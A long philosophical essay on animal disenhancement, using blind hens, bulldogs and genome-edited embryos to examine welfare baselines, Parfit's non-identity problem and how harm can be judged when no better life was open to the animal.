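They also suggest why the idea repels people. Quick technical fixes for biological problems usually fail, and blindness usually makes life harder, so reacting against such proposals is sensible in everyday life. But that reaction doesn't settle what to think about a case where the fix works.

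### Two kinds of hen in two kinds of housing

Suppose researchers could score a hen's welfare, with higher scores being better. All the scores here are invented. In the crowded housing, a large flock has little to peck at except other hens. The spacious housing has a small flock, plenty of litter and attentive staff. Space alone would not be enough. Compassion in Food Business' *Welfare of Hens in Cage-free Systems* (2024) lists feather pecking and broken keel bones among the problems that can occur without cages.

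| Invented welfare scores | Crowded housing | Spacious housing |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted hens | 20 | 70 |
| Blind hens | 30 | 50 |
| Effect of blindness | 10 better, passes | 20 worse, fails |

The test requires that a modified animal be no worse off, and blindness passes it in crowded housing but not in spacious housing. If the best available alternative is a sighted hen in spacious housing, a blind hen in crowded housing fails the test by 40 points.

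Comparing the blind hen with the best alternative, a sighted hen in spacious housing, changes both the bird and the housing, and there is no fixed way to divide the 40-point loss between them. If crowding is counted first, it lowers welfare by 50 points and blindness then raises it by 10. If blindness is counted first, it lowers welfare by 20 points and crowding lowers it by another 20. A defender of blind hens can therefore use the same four numbers to argue that blindness helps, and an opponent can use them to argue that it accounts for half the loss.

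The best alternative might also be a different bird in the same crowded housing. Muir (1996) selected hens for survival in cages with several birds. Annual mortality in those cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as for unselected hens housed alone. Durham (2009), in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard*, describes a similar line from the US Department of Agriculture and Purdue University, which laid as well as commercial hens and, without the usual beak trimming, survived better. Its mortality in shared cages was still 20%, and survival is only one part of welfare. But if a gentler sighted hen would score 35 in the crowded housing, the blind hen falls 5 points short of her in the same conditions.

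A breeding company may sell one line of hens to both kinds of farm. Let *p* be the proportion of those hens that live in crowded housing. The average effect of blindness is then 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. A farmer can also rebuild a shed while keeping the same line, so a modification that suits today's housing can become a burden later. If a farmer keeps a blind line for ten years, blindness is a net gain only if the housing stays crowded for more than six years and eight months.

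### A definition that depends on circumstances

Shriver builds this dependence into his definition of "disenhancement", which he adapts from a definition of human enhancement by Julian Savulescu and colleagues. On Shriver's definition, a change to an animal's biology or psychology is a disenhancement if it lowers the animal's chance of a good life in the relevant circumstances, and an enhancement if it raises that chance. A modification therefore counts as neither until someone specifies the circumstances.

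His example is hornless cattle. Suppose a parasite in one place causes itching and infected wounds, and horns, both an animal's own and those of the rest of the herd, are very good at keeping it in check. Breeding cattle without horns would make them worse off there, so it would be a disenhancement. The same genetic change would make no difference to their welfare in a place without the parasite, where the weather is mild enough that horns don't matter for controlling body temperature.

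In this example, a hornless cow keeps most of the protection if the rest of the herd has horns, but loses it if every animal is hornless. Hens could show the opposite pattern. A single blind hen in a sighted flock has birds to follow but may still get pecked, while a wholly blind flock may have less pecking but no sighted bird to follow. A trial that puts a few modified animals in an ordinary flock could therefore mislead us about what happens when a farmer replaces the whole flock.

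Taken literally, the phrase "chance of a good life" leaves out improvements that still fall short of a good life. Suppose a good life starts at 60 points. In the crowded housing, the sighted hens are at 20 and the blind hens at 30, so neither have any chance of a good life. Blindness would then be neither an enhancement nor a disenhancement, even though it makes the hens better off. Shriver clearly means to count such improvements, because he treats removing pain as an enhancement if it has no bad effects on the animal. Defining "enhancement" and "disenhancement" by expected welfare would be clearer.

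Shriver says that an enhancement under this definition can still be wrong, for example if it harms others or makes people complicit in an unjust practice. So calling blind hens in a crowded shed "enhanced" would leave open whether anyone should breed them. But the word sounds like approval, and a company would be more likely to advertise that its hens are enhanced than that they live in a crowded shed.

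### Why not use the norm for the species?

The species norm doesn't depend on where an animal is kept. Hens normally see, so a blind hen falls short of the norm wherever she lives. But Shriver argues that this norm is irrelevant for animals under human control. If "normal" means average, the norm mostly describes animals in confinement, and he compares using it to working out normal human functioning from people in prison. If "normal" means what wild ancestors could do, the norm includes traits such as constant vigilance and aggression, which may only make life worse in a confined space.

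Shriver's argument doesn't rule out a third option, that the norm could be what hens do when they have space, litter and company, however few hens now have them. The prison comparison supports this option, since the natural remedy is to look at people who are free. But we have to choose the conditions for this norm by asking where hens fare well, which already relies on a judgement about welfare. The norm is then a useful guide to which abilities usually matter to a hen, rather than an alternative to welfare as the thing to compare.

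Shriver's argument is stronger for traits that do an animal no good. Reducing the anxiety of a hen who will never meet a predator moves her further from the norm, but it is hard to see how it makes her worse off. In the invented table, blindness would be the same shortfall from the norm in both kinds of housing, even though it helps in one of them. People who value a natural life for its own sake may accept that result, but they would then be using the objective list theory of welfare and would have to defend it.

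Evolutionary fitness is a worse basis for comparison. On farms, people control which animals breed and how long they live, so a trait that would help a wild bird survive may do nothing for a hen. If fitness instead means whatever leads people to breed more of an animal, the results are absurd, as Shriver shows with the example of headless, brainless "birds" that turn liquid feed into eggs. Farmers might breed them in huge numbers, which would make them enhanced chickens. The real blind hens had poor fertility in the 1985 study, when blind males had trouble mating. That counts heavily against their fitness, but we can't tell from this how much any of the birds minded.

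### Which alternative is relevant?

Shriver's definition still requires someone to decide which circumstances are relevant. One approach is to use the housing the animals are most likely to live in. Thompson's *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?* defines "blind chicken" strategies as genetic ways to relieve stress or other harm to birds in intensive production, which makes intensive production the setting for the comparison. United Poultry Concerns' *The Experimental Use of Chickens and Other Birds* quotes him telling a 2001 meeting that blind chickens "would be more humane" if the individual animal's welfare is what really matters. The claim is conditional, and Thompson also takes the intuition against blind hens seriously.

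An essay published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre gives the practical case for comparing animals in the conditions they are likely to live in, though it is about removing the ability to feel pain rather than the ability to see. Demand for factory-farmed meat is growing as developing countries become richer, so more animals will suffer on such farms. According to the essay, if they are going to live this way, we should ask what would make their lives less bad. This is hard to fault for anyone who has no influence over the housing, because comparing the hens with birds in a barn that nobody will build does not help them.

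But even someone who only wants an accurate forecast should include all the likely settings, weighted by their chances, and not just the most likely one. Suppose a line of hens has a 60% chance of living in crowded housing and a 40% chance of living in spacious housing. Blindness passes the test in crowded housing, but with the invented scores its expected effect across both settings is 30 × 0.6 − 20 = −2, a small loss.

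The modification may also change the housing. Crowding affected the performance of Ali's blind hens less, so a farmer who kept such hens might lose less production by adding more birds. If the extra crowding lowered the blind hens' score from 30 to 18, they would be worse off than the sighted hens at 20. The comparison should therefore be between blind hens in the housing farmers would use for them and sighted hens in the housing farmers would otherwise have used. It is unknown whether farmers would crowd blind hens more, but they would have a commercial incentive to do so.

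The rival approach is to compare the modified animal with one in the housing that its keeper could and should provide. This captures many people's complaint about blind hens, that the farmer ought to fix the shed. Philosophers call the general form of this disagreement actualism versus possibilism, the debate over whether what you ought to do now depends on what you will in fact do later or on what you could do.

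If we compare the animals in the housing their keeper should provide, we first need to know what keepers owe their animals. We can't then use the finding that the blind hen is "worse off" as independent proof that her keeper has wronged her, because the comparison already depends on a view about the keeper's duties. The housing a keeper could provide is also too generous a standard by itself, since a rich enough farmer could give every hen a garden. A more modest standard would be the best housing that other commercial farmers already run. We can check what that is, and it fits the demand by Sandøe and colleagues that a better alternative be likely and not just conceivable.

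### When the keeper created the bad surroundings

Poultry scientists used the crowded cage as a baseline before anyone proposed blind hens. AlterNet's *Should Farm Animals Be Genetically Modified to Remove Their Capacity to Feel* (2018) quotes the researcher James Craig, who wrote in 1981 that removing part of a hen's beak causes temporary pain but "can be of much benefit to the welfare of the group". The article adds that these hens lived in battery cages, where they had no outlet for natural pecking. Craig could have been right about the benefit, but the hens needed it because people had put them in those cages.

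If a kennel owner packs dogs together until they fight and then pulls out their teeth, the dogs may well be better off than if they went on biting one another. A vet who can't change the kennel might reasonably give that as a reason for the operation, but it doesn't excuse the owner, who could give the dogs more room.

The same fact about welfare can therefore justify one person's choice but not another's. Blind hens may fare better than sighted hens in a crowded shed, whoever built it. But a farmer who could afford better housing can't treat the crowding as fixed when choosing between them, because the crowding is also the farmer's choice.

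Hornless cattle are a less clear case. Much of their advantage is that they don't have to be dehorned, which is painful. Farmers create that baseline as well, but they have some reason to, since horned cattle can injure people and each other. If there is no affordable way to keep horned cattle safely, it is fair to compare hornless cattle with dehorned ones. If farmers could keep them safely with more space or better handling, the comparison is more doubtful.

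In the egg industry, several companies share control over the hen's surroundings. A breeding company designs the hen and a farmer runs the shed, often under pressure from a retailer that wants cheap eggs. Each can say that it has to take the others' behaviour as given and so didn't choose the crowding. The breeder has a better excuse than the farmer, because it doesn't own the shed, but that excuse is incomplete if the breeder sells a hen whose main attraction is that she makes a crowded shed viable.

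A regulator could require a modified line to pass both in the housing where farmers will keep it and in the best housing in ordinary commercial use. Blind hens would fail in the second. The requirement would stop companies from using bad sheds to justify modifications that would be harmful in good ones, but it could block an improvement for hens that are going to live in bad sheds anyway. With the invented scores, if blind hens were banned and the crowded sheds stayed the same, flocks would score 20 instead of 30. The ban would help hens only if it led farmers to adopt gentler sighted birds or better housing.

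## Is the modified being the same individual that would otherwise have existed?

Studies of blind and sighted hens compare different groups of birds, but people often argue about blind hens as if they were comparing two possible lives of the same bird. In 2008, for example, Thompson wrote that individual blind chickens are better off than they might otherwise be. This can be true of a particular hen only if she could have existed with sight. Derek Parfit's work on human reproduction gives a strong reason to think that a hen from a blind line could not have existed with sight.

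### The child of a fourteen-year-old

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. We tell her that having a child now will be worse for her child, because she could give her child a better start in life if she waited until she had grown up. She has the child anyway, and he gets a poor start. But if she had waited, he would never have existed, because she would have had a different child from a different egg and sperm. As long as his life is worth living, her decision was not worse for him.

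The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents the non-identity problem as a clash between three intuitions. The first is that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for someone. The second is that giving someone a flawed life that is worth having, when they could have had no other, does not make things worse for them. The third is that some acts of that kind are clearly wrong. At least one of these must be false. Philosophers most often reject the first, so they have to find another reason why such acts are wrong.

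The problem extends beyond teenage parents, because small changes in timing affect which sperm meets which egg. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television broadcasts an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After a couple of centuries, a policy that alters daily life will have produced an entirely different population. Animal breeding does this much faster, because breeders decide which animals mate and when.

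### Could she have come from another egg?

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke asked whether Queen Elizabeth II could have had different parents. Another couple might have had a daughter who became queen, but Kripke could not see how a person from a totally different egg and sperm could be the same woman. He thought that "anything coming from a different origin would not be this object".

Zuradzki, a philosopher discussing this passage in relation to genome editing, calls the general thesis rather vague. It could mean that a being must have its actual parents, its exact genes, or the exact matter it grew from. The choice matters for a hen whose embryo was edited to make her blind. If she had to have her exact genes, a sighted chick from the same egg would have been a different hen, but if she only had to come from the same matter, that chick could have been her.

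Parfit's argument relies on a weaker claim than Kripke's. Parfit describes a rival view, on which you could have grown from different cells if the resulting life had been enough like yours. On this view, if Plato's parents had had no children and another Greek couple had had a son who wrote *The Republic*, that son would have been Plato. But people who hold this view should still admit that if your mother had conceived a few months later, the child would not in fact have been you. The view is also hard to apply to hens, which have no achievement like writing *The Republic* to identify them. It is unclear what would make one sighted bird, out of all those that might have hatched, the bird that a particular blind hen would have been.

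The puzzle depends on a claim about harm as well as one about identity. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* (Kahn, 2025) pairs the claim that you could not have had other parents with the claim that something harms you only if you are better off in a nearby possible world where it doesn't happen. Together, these claims imply that having the parents you have can't harm you, because no possible world contains you with better ones. Avoiding that conclusion requires giving up one of the two claims.

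### Palmer's two chickens

Clare Palmer applied this reasoning to disenhanced animals in a 2011 reply to Thompson. Her argument covers only changes that people make before an animal exists and that lead to a different animal existing, so it excludes surgery. It also covers only animals that can still have good and bad experiences. An animal that felt nothing would raise the separate question of whether it had any moral status.

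Suppose a breeder has bred a chicken to be blind. If the breeder had used sighted stock, a different chicken would have hatched instead. The blind chicken therefore had no alternative life as a sighted one, so the breeder has neither harmed nor benefited her in the comparative sense.

This means critics can't say that breeding harmed the blind hen, and Thompson can't say that it benefited her. Thompson had criticised opponents of disenhancement for confusing claims about a species with claims about individuals, and Palmer suspected him of a similar mistake. A has fewer abilities than most chickens, but she could never have had more, so the breeder has taken nothing away from her. Palmer therefore found the word "disenhancement" awkward here.

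Palmer extended the argument to animal rights. When the breeder acts, no bird yet exists whose rights the breeder could infringe. The same reasoning applies to a supposed right to an open future, which some philosophers use to object to parents who close off too many of a child's options. A defender of animal rights could still object to how a farmer uses the hen once she exists, but that would not be an objection to breeding her blind.

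This part of the argument is sound only if we distinguish the fact that A did not exist when the breeder acted from the fact that A would not have existed if the breeder had acted otherwise. The first fact does little to show that the breeder did not harm A. In Parfit's example, someone leaves a man-trap on his land, and ten years later it maims a five-year-old child. The child did not exist when he set the trap, but he plainly harmed the child, who would have existed anyway and kept the use of both legs. The breeder's defence against the charge of harm rests on the second fact.

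This argument does not undermine comparisons with the parent stock or with a life worth living. Palmer also allows that disenhancement might reduce the total amount of suffering in the world. A shed of blind hens could contain less suffering than a shed of sighted ones without any individual hen being better off. But the version of Rollin's rule that Bavidge reports cannot be used to judge a hen like A, because it compares each animal with itself.

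### Timing and method

How far Palmer's conclusion reaches depends on what people did to the animal, and at what stage.

| Method | What would have happened without it | Could the same individual have existed unmodified? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the parents | Other birds mate and other chicks hatch | No |
| Choosing among embryos | Someone uses a different embryo, or the same one for another reason | No, because the chosen embryo already had the trait |
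| Editing an egg or sperm | A different egg and sperm usually meet | In principle, but seldom in practice |
| Editing an existing embryo | The embryo develops unedited, or nobody uses it | Usually, if the edit is modest |
| Treating an adult | She carries on as she was | Yes |

Editing an egg or a sperm may not change which individual comes into existence, even though neither is yet an animal. Douglas and Devolder (2021), in *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit*, give a good reason to think so. They imagine changing one gene in an egg, with the sole effect that the person who grows from it will feel a tingling in his left little finger for five minutes at the age of 70. It would be strange to say that this replaced him with somebody else. They think larger changes, such as preventing a serious heart condition, could preserve identity too. But the edited individual has an unedited counterpart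 only if the same egg would have met the same sperm without the edit. Editing takes time and changes how fertilisation happens, so in practice a different pair would almost always have met.

Editing an embryo doesn't change which egg and sperm it came from, so the remaining question is how much an edit can change before it produces someone else. In *Reasons and Reproduction*, McMahan and Savulescu (2023) place a slight change in eye colour, which surely leaves the same person, at one extreme and radical alterations, which might include a change of biological sex, at the other. They think it reasonable to suppose that an edit causing only deafness preserves identity, but they admit that they have no general theory to support this. Blindness seems similar in this respect, so a hen blinded by an edit to her embryo is probably the same hen who would otherwise have seen.

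The Beltsville pigs belong with the edited embryos. Researchers injected the growth-hormone gene into fertilised eggs, which then developed inside sows. Comstock argues in *Should We Genetically Engineer Hogs?* that this wronged the pigs themselves, even if the scientists first did the wrong to eggs. He compares it to damaging a human egg or embryo, which wrongs the girl it will become. If each pig was once that fertilised egg, or at least would have grown from it without the injection, Comstock is right that these pigs could have had healthier lives. But he doesn't ask whether the sows would have conceived the same embryos without the experiment. If the researchers arranged the matings for the experiment, the pigs would not have existed without it.

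In commercial farming, a company would edit only a few founder embryos and breed the rest of its birds from them. Every later bird in the line exists because two particular birds mated at a particular time. If nobody had edited the founders, the company would have bred different birds, and different chicks would have hatched. So if ten edited founders led to a million laying hens, only the founders could have lived unedited. The million hens are in the same position as Palmer's chicken A, even though their blindness began with an edit rather than selective breeding.

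### Edited Larry and Selected Barry

Bioethicists have debated embryo editing mainly because it matters for human medicine. Douglas and Devolder illustrate the issue with two invented couples who carry cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. One couple's only embryo would develop the disease, so they have it edited, and it grows into a healthy boy called Larry. The other couple has two embryos and chooses the one free of the disease, which grows into a healthy boy called Barry. According to *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis*, editing could prevent a disease in a future child, whereas selection avoids having a child with the disease.

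Several writers concluded that editing has a moral advantage over selection because only editing benefits somebody. Douglas and Devolder reply that this depends on what Larry's parents would have done if they had not edited the embryo. They wanted a child without cystic fibrosis, so they would probably have discarded the embryo and tried again, or used a donor. In that case Larry would never have existed, so editing did not make him better off than he would otherwise have been.

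The more serious a disease is, the less likely it is that curing it in an embryo benefits the child, because the parents are less likely to have used the embryo unedited. If Larry's embryo had carried only Gilbert's syndrome, a common liver condition that usually causes no symptoms, his parents would probably have used it unedited. Larry would then have existed either way, and removing the condition would have benefited him slightly.

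The argument so far assumes that the embryo already exists when the parents decide to edit, but often it would not. *Heritable human genome editing* points out that people who choose editing before they begin IVF will be creating embryos in order to edit them, and that this decision affects who can be born. Something like this happened when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos that became the twins known as Lulu and Nana, trying to make them immune to HIV. Without the plan to edit, there would have been no IVF and the twins would not have existed. The edits may have left each embryo the same individual, but the experiment still determined which children existed.

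Sparrow (2021), in *Human germline genome editing*, argues that practical difficulties mean genome editing will normally affect which child is born. Editing may change some cells of an embryo and miss others, so testing a few cells doesn't show what the rest contain. It may also cause unwanted changes elsewhere in the genome. Editing sperm or eggs before fertilisation would avoid embryos with a mix of edited and unedited cells, but nobody can check an edited sperm without destroying it. A clinic will therefore have to edit or create several embryos, test them and choose the best. Sparrow observes that editing seems to have changed one individual if we trace the history of the chosen embryo, but seems to have led to one child existing instead of another if we trace the events that led to the birth. He concludes that, for the foreseeable future, genome editing will almost never harm or benefit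 the person it produces.

In *Epigenetics, harm and identity*, Räsänen and Smajdor (2022) find Sparrow's claim plausible up to a point, but object that he overlooks epigenetics, the chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering their sequence. If epigenetic changes help determine identity, many ordinary influences would change who exists, perhaps including what a mother eats. That is hard to accept, so it seems better not to tie identity so closely to the exact state of the genome.

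McMahan and Savulescu offer the most important reply to Sparrow and to Douglas and Devolder. Suppose parents implanted an embryo with a terrible disorder that they could have edited out, and that they would have discarded the embryo if they hadn't implanted it unedited. Their son can reasonably say that he doesn't care what they would have done, because they *could* have enabled him to live without the disorder. McMahan and Savulescu argue that if leaving the embryo unedited was worse for him, editing it would have been better for him.

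They answer Sparrow's point about multiple embryos in a similar way, using the example of parents who want a child with a disorder, insert the gene into several embryos, and implant the one with the most severe form. These parents could not defend themselves by telling the child that they would have used another embryo if that one had been less badly affected. The child could have existed without the disorder, and the parents caused the disorder.

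Other examples count against judging harm and benefit by what would have happened otherwise. If Bob punches Frank, and would have set him on fire if he hadn't, it is absurd to say that the punch benefited Frank. Douglas and Devolder accept that this is a hard problem for the usual definition of harm and benefit. They try three repairs to the definition, but under each one editing still doesn't benefit many of the children in question.

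Much of this disagreement comes from confusing whether the individual could have had an unmodified life with whether it would have had one if nobody had made the modification. An edited embryo normally could have developed unedited, even when its makers would never have allowed it to. McMahan and Savulescu are right that this possibility can matter. But they choose between the possible alternatives by asking what the child could fairly complain about, which is already a moral judgement. A comparison chosen this way, like one with the housing a keeper ought to provide, can't then be used as independent proof that someone did wrong.

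Their reply also exposes a gap in Palmer's argument. Palmer says chicken A could not have existed without being blind. That was a safe assumption when breeding was the only method under discussion, but if a technician could repair the faulty gene in A's embryo, A could have hatched with sight. Breeding her from those parents would still not have harmed her, because she would not otherwise have existed, but leaving her embryo unrepaired might have. Nobody is likely to repair embryos one by one in a laying flock, but whether a flaw is unavoidable depends partly on the technology available.

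A company might want to use the reply instead to claim credit for benefiting the birds it edits. Douglas and Devolder draw on the philosopher Tina Rulli, who argues that even when parents would certainly have gone ahead with an affected embryo, they were free not to, so editing it lacks the moral urgency of curing a sick child. A company that edits an embryo to spare a hen distress in a crowded shed was also free not to hatch her. It may have made her life better than it would have been, but it can't present the edit as a rescue from a life she was bound to have.

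### Should the timing matter?

Palmer saw that her conclusion was awkward. Suppose a farmer gives adult chickens a chemical that makes their embryos blind. Those embryos would otherwise have become sighted birds, so the chemical harms the chicks or, if blindness helps them in that shed, benefits them. If the farmer instead breeds from a blind line, the chicks are just as blind and live in the same shed. But on Palmer's view, breeding them neither harms nor benefits them, because they would not otherwise have existed. Most people see no moral difference between the two cases.

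Parfit designed a case to test this intuition. Two medical programmes would each prevent 1,000 children a year from being born with the same disability, but there is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that damages the child they are carrying, and treat it. The second would test women who are planning to conceive for a condition that causes the same disability but always disappears within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. Cancelling the first programme is worse for particular children, who would otherwise have been born without the disability, but cancelling the second is worse for no one, because waiting would have led to different children being born.

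Parfit was inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile. If the second would prevent slightly more cases, he would prefer it. He also reported that first realising that policies change who exists did not make him less concerned about their effects on future generations.

McMahan and Savulescu hold that we can have moral reasons for a choice whether or not it makes anyone better or worse off, but that these reasons are generally stronger when it does. They compare saving a 60-year-old, who will then live to 80, with causing a person who will live to 80 to exist instead of a different person who would live only to 60. Each choice adds 20 years of life, but most people think there is more reason to save the 60-year-old.

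This is a less controlled test than Parfit's. The 60-year-old already exists, and may have plans, a family and a fear of dying. Any of these could explain the stronger reason to save her. In Parfit's case, none of the children has been conceived when the decision is made, so the main difference is whether the same children would have existed either way. McMahan and Savulescu's deafness example is better. They think it is worse to edit a hearing embryo to make it deaf than to select a deaf embryo. Many people may agree, though perhaps partly because they object to actively damaging a healthy embryo.

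Even if we accept their view for people, it may make little difference for hens. A person with an avoidable disability can resent the parents who caused it and think about the life he or she might have had. As far as anyone knows, a blind hen can do neither. Her daily life is the same whether a chemical blinded her or she was bred blind. Anyone who applies the comparative idea of harm consistently must accept that only the chemical harmed her. This is hard to believe only if we also conclude that breeding her blind is therefore beyond criticism.

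Courts have already faced this difficulty with human births. In "wrongful life" claims, a child with a genetic disorder sues medical staff who negligently failed to warn the parents or gave them a false test result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the staff can answer that their mistake did not harm the child, who would never have existed without it. On this reasoning, staff could know in advance that the most obvious victims of their negligence would have no claim.

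A rule that protected animals only from comparative harm would give companies a similar defence. A hatchery that blinded the embryos in a thousand eggs already in its incubators would break the rule. Another hatchery could breed a thousand equally blind chicks from blind parents, no better off than the first hatchery's, and comply with the rule because those chicks would not otherwise have existed.

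## What can be wrong with a modification if no better life was open to the being?

The hatchery that breeds from blind parents can answer the charge that it made its chicks worse off than they would otherwise have been. Roberts and Wasserman begin *Harming Future Persons* by asking whether bringing a person into existence can harm that person, and whether an act that harms no one can be wrong. To bring a different charge against the hatchery, a critic needs the answer to only one of these questions to be yes.

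The charge that fails can be stated exactly. Suppose someone does act A, and B is what would have happened otherwise. Write w(b, A) for the lifetime welfare of a being b if A happens, and w(b, B) for its lifetime welfare if B happens. Then A harms b in the comparative sense if b exists either way and

w(b, A) < w(b, B).

The size of the harm is w(b, B) − w(b, A). If a hen would have scored 50 with her sight and scores 35 because somebody blinded her, the harm is 15. For a hen from a blind line, w(b, B) is undefined because she doesn't exist under B, so the subtraction can't be done. Some philosophers set w(b, B) to zero, but they have to argue for this, because an undefined value is not the same as zero.

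### A bulldog and a blind hen

Two invented cases show how much the judgment of a modification depends on what replaces the comparative test. From here on, a score of zero marks the boundary between a life worth living and one not worth living.

In one case, a breeder produces an English bulldog whose life scores +20 instead of a mongrel whose life would have scored +60. In the other, a farmer with a crowded shed hatches a blind hen whose life scores −10 instead of a sighted hen whose life would have scored −30. Neither the bulldog nor the blind hen could have been the animal that would otherwise have existed.

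Palmer describes a bulldog from a line of champions. She is healthy as a puppy, but is very likely to develop hip dysplasia and skin disease, and may struggle to breathe. If she has puppies, she will probably need a Caesarean, because their heads may be too big for an ordinary birth. The studies Palmer cites suggest a lifespan of between 4.6 and 6.7 years. The RSPCA's *The Shape of Suffering* lists English bulldogs among the animals commonly affected by extreme body shapes, but notes that not every individual has a severe abnormality. In Palmer's example, the bulldog has a loving home and prompt veterinary care, so whatever is still wrong with her life comes from how people bred her.

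### Comparing different animals

The simplest alternative is to compare the animals that exist with the ones that would have existed in their place, rather than ask whether the same animal could have fared better. Parfit proposed a principle of this sort, the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q, for choices that don't affect how many people will ever live. Under Q, one outcome is worse than another if the people who live in it are worse off than the people who would have lived in the other. If Q is extended to animals, the bulldog's birth is 40 points worse than the alternative and the blind hen's is 20 points better.

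The best argument for Q is that it treats like cases alike. Most people see no moral difference between blinding embryos with a chemical and breeding from a blind line, and Q implies that there is none. Q also gives a sensible explanation of what is wrong with breeding bulldogs, which is that the breeder could have bred a healthier dog instead. Palmer observes that if bulldogs were the only dogs anyone could breed, a view of this sort would favour breeding them, provided their lives were worth living.

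Many philosophers still ask for whom the bulldog outcome is worse. Murphy and Kabasenche, in *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context*, call such impersonal harms vacuous because nobody can point to the animal that suffers them. But Q is a claim about which outcome is worse and doesn't imply that anyone was harmed. Rejecting Q on these grounds requires assuming that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, which is very close to the assumption that created the non-identity problem.

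The philosopher Caspar Hare tried to answer the "for whom" question directly in *Voices from Another World* (2007). He distinguished claims about a particular individual (*de re*) from claims about whoever fits a description (*de dicto*). *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (Räsänen 2023) illustrates a *de dicto* claim with a castaway's message in a bottle that promises $10,000 to "you", meaning whoever finds it.

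Hare's main example is Tess, a road safety officer who makes accident injuries less severe by getting drivers to wear seat belts. But fastening a belt delays a driver by a few seconds, and accidents depend on split-second timing, so most of the people who crashed last year would not have crashed without her rules. Tess made things worse for those particular people, but she still did her job, which was to make things better for the accident victims, whoever they turned out to be. Räsänen argues that parents have a similar job with respect to "their child", and on this view a dog breeder might have one with respect to "the next dog this family gets".

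The philosopher David Boonin objects that "better for the victims" could mean either that whoever crashes loses less health than the other possible victim would have, or that they end up healthier than the other would have been. Tess would not deserve praise for steering accidents towards athletes, so her case supports only the first meaning. But parents who select an embryo that will become a blind child do not reduce that child's health, so only the second meaning counts against them.

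Räsänen replies with a case in which the final level of health seems to matter. A water inspector has to send contaminated water to one of two districts. People who fall ill would drop from 100 points of health to 90 in the rich district, and from 80 to 75 in the poor one. Räsänen thinks the inspector should send the water to the rich district, though the loss there is twice as large, because the victims would end up at 90 rather than 75.

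But in another of Boonin's cases, a new doctor has twice as many applicants as places. If "my patients" should end up as healthy as possible, the doctor should take the healthiest applicants, which is absurd. Räsänen answers that the doctor is handing out benefits while the inspector is protecting people from harm, and that creating a child is more like protecting someone from harm. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that choosing the blind child is a harm, which the *de dicto* approach was supposed to establish. The principle that we should spare people who are already badly off could also explain the water case. And all of the inspector's residents exist whatever she does, so we may learn little from their case about choosing whom to create.

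Hare has a separate argument, which *Anti-Haecceitism and Personal Concerns* (2011) discusses as "morphing". It uses a series of possible worlds in which Jack becomes a little different and a little better off at every step, until the last world contains somebody else. If we should prefer each world to the one before, we should prefer the last to the first. The objection is that at some step the individual is no longer the Jack we cared about, and we may reasonably want to stop before then. This is a good objection for someone who already loves Jack, but a breeder deciding which unborn puppy to produce isn't yet attached to a particular one.

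A more practical difficulty is choosing the description. Palmer borrows an example from Clark Wolf, in which a couple's will leaves their car to a fourth child they haven't yet conceived. The will works because it doesn't matter which child fills the role. But people breed bulldogs for the flat face that impairs their breathing, so any dog that fills the role of "our next bulldog" will have much the same trouble. Palmer concludes that such placeholders don't help much where the harmful feature is the purpose of the breeding. With the invented scores, "the family's next dog" is 40 points worse off, but "the family's next bulldog" is no worse off. If the breeder could just as easily have produced mongrels, though, choosing the narrower description looks like a way of avoiding the comparison.

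Rollin's principle needs little revision after this change, because it already compares different animals, but it wrongly compares each new animal with its parent stock. The bulldog's parents probably score about +20 too, so she would pass if the principle covered ordinary breeding. Under Q she fails by 40 points. A version of the principle based on Q would compare each new animal with the one that would otherwise have been born, whoever its parents were.

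### Comparing a life with never existing

If we put zero in the formula for an animal that would never have existed, the bulldog is 20 points better off than if nobody had bred her, and the blind hen is 10 points worse off. In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, Bykvist and Campbell (2020) explain why comparing existence with nonexistence is attractive. Most people think that creating a miserable person makes the world worse and creating an ecstatic one makes it better, and both claims are easy to justify if existing can be worse or better for a person than never existing. But such comparisons seem to require that things can be better or worse for someone in a world that doesn't contain her.

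John Broome, a British philosopher, turned this into a short argument. If it is better for the bulldog to exist than never to have existed, then it would have been worse for her never to have existed. But if she had never existed, there would have been no bulldog for anything to be worse for. So it can't be better for her to exist than never to have existed.

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject the first step. They treat "better for" as a relation between a being and two outcomes, and say the being only has to exist to stand in it. The bulldog exists, so it can be true that her life is better for her than never having lived. If nobody had bred her, that would not have been worse for her, because she wouldn't have existed to stand in the relation. They explain the relation by what a guardian angel who cared only about the being would prefer on its behalf. The blind hen's guardian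 angel would prefer that she had never hatched.

If eating is better for me than fasting, I expect it to be worse for me if I fast. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's reply commits them to saying that this inference fails when one of the outcomes doesn't contain me. That is odd, but perhaps no odder than the case itself. Ingmar Persson, whom Bykvist and Campbell discuss, goes further and defends the claim that things can be better or worse for merely possible beings, who never exist. According to *Existence*, Hare too holds that merely possible people have interests and matter morally. Judging the hen doesn't require these larger commitments.

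A more cautious position avoids comparing existence with non-existence. *Possible People* holds that coming into existence can benefit someone without being better for him than never existing. If he would exist in either of two outcomes, a greater benefit of this kind is also better for him than a lesser one. This view implies that the bulldog's life is good for her and the blind hen's is bad for her, without assigning any value to non-existence. The practical implications for a breeder are much the same under either theory.

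A farmer has a reason, for the hen's sake, not to hatch a hen whose life would score −10, but nobody owes it to an unborn bulldog to breed her. This applies the reasoning in Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, which imagines two buttons. One would create Eve, who would have 60 happy years. If nobody presses it, there will be no Eve to complain. The other would create Zeke, whose life would be miserable, so pressing it would create someone with a complaint.

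The main objection to judging in this way is that it excuses too much. Palmer describes a breeder who notices that children soon tire of their pets. She develops dogs that live for about two years, then get an untreatable disease and die within a couple of weeks. She sells them to parents who would not accept a dog that lived longer. If the dogs' lives are worth living, existence only benefits them. Q gives no grounds for objection either, because without these dogs there would be no others in their place. Palmer expects many people to find the business outrageous anyway.

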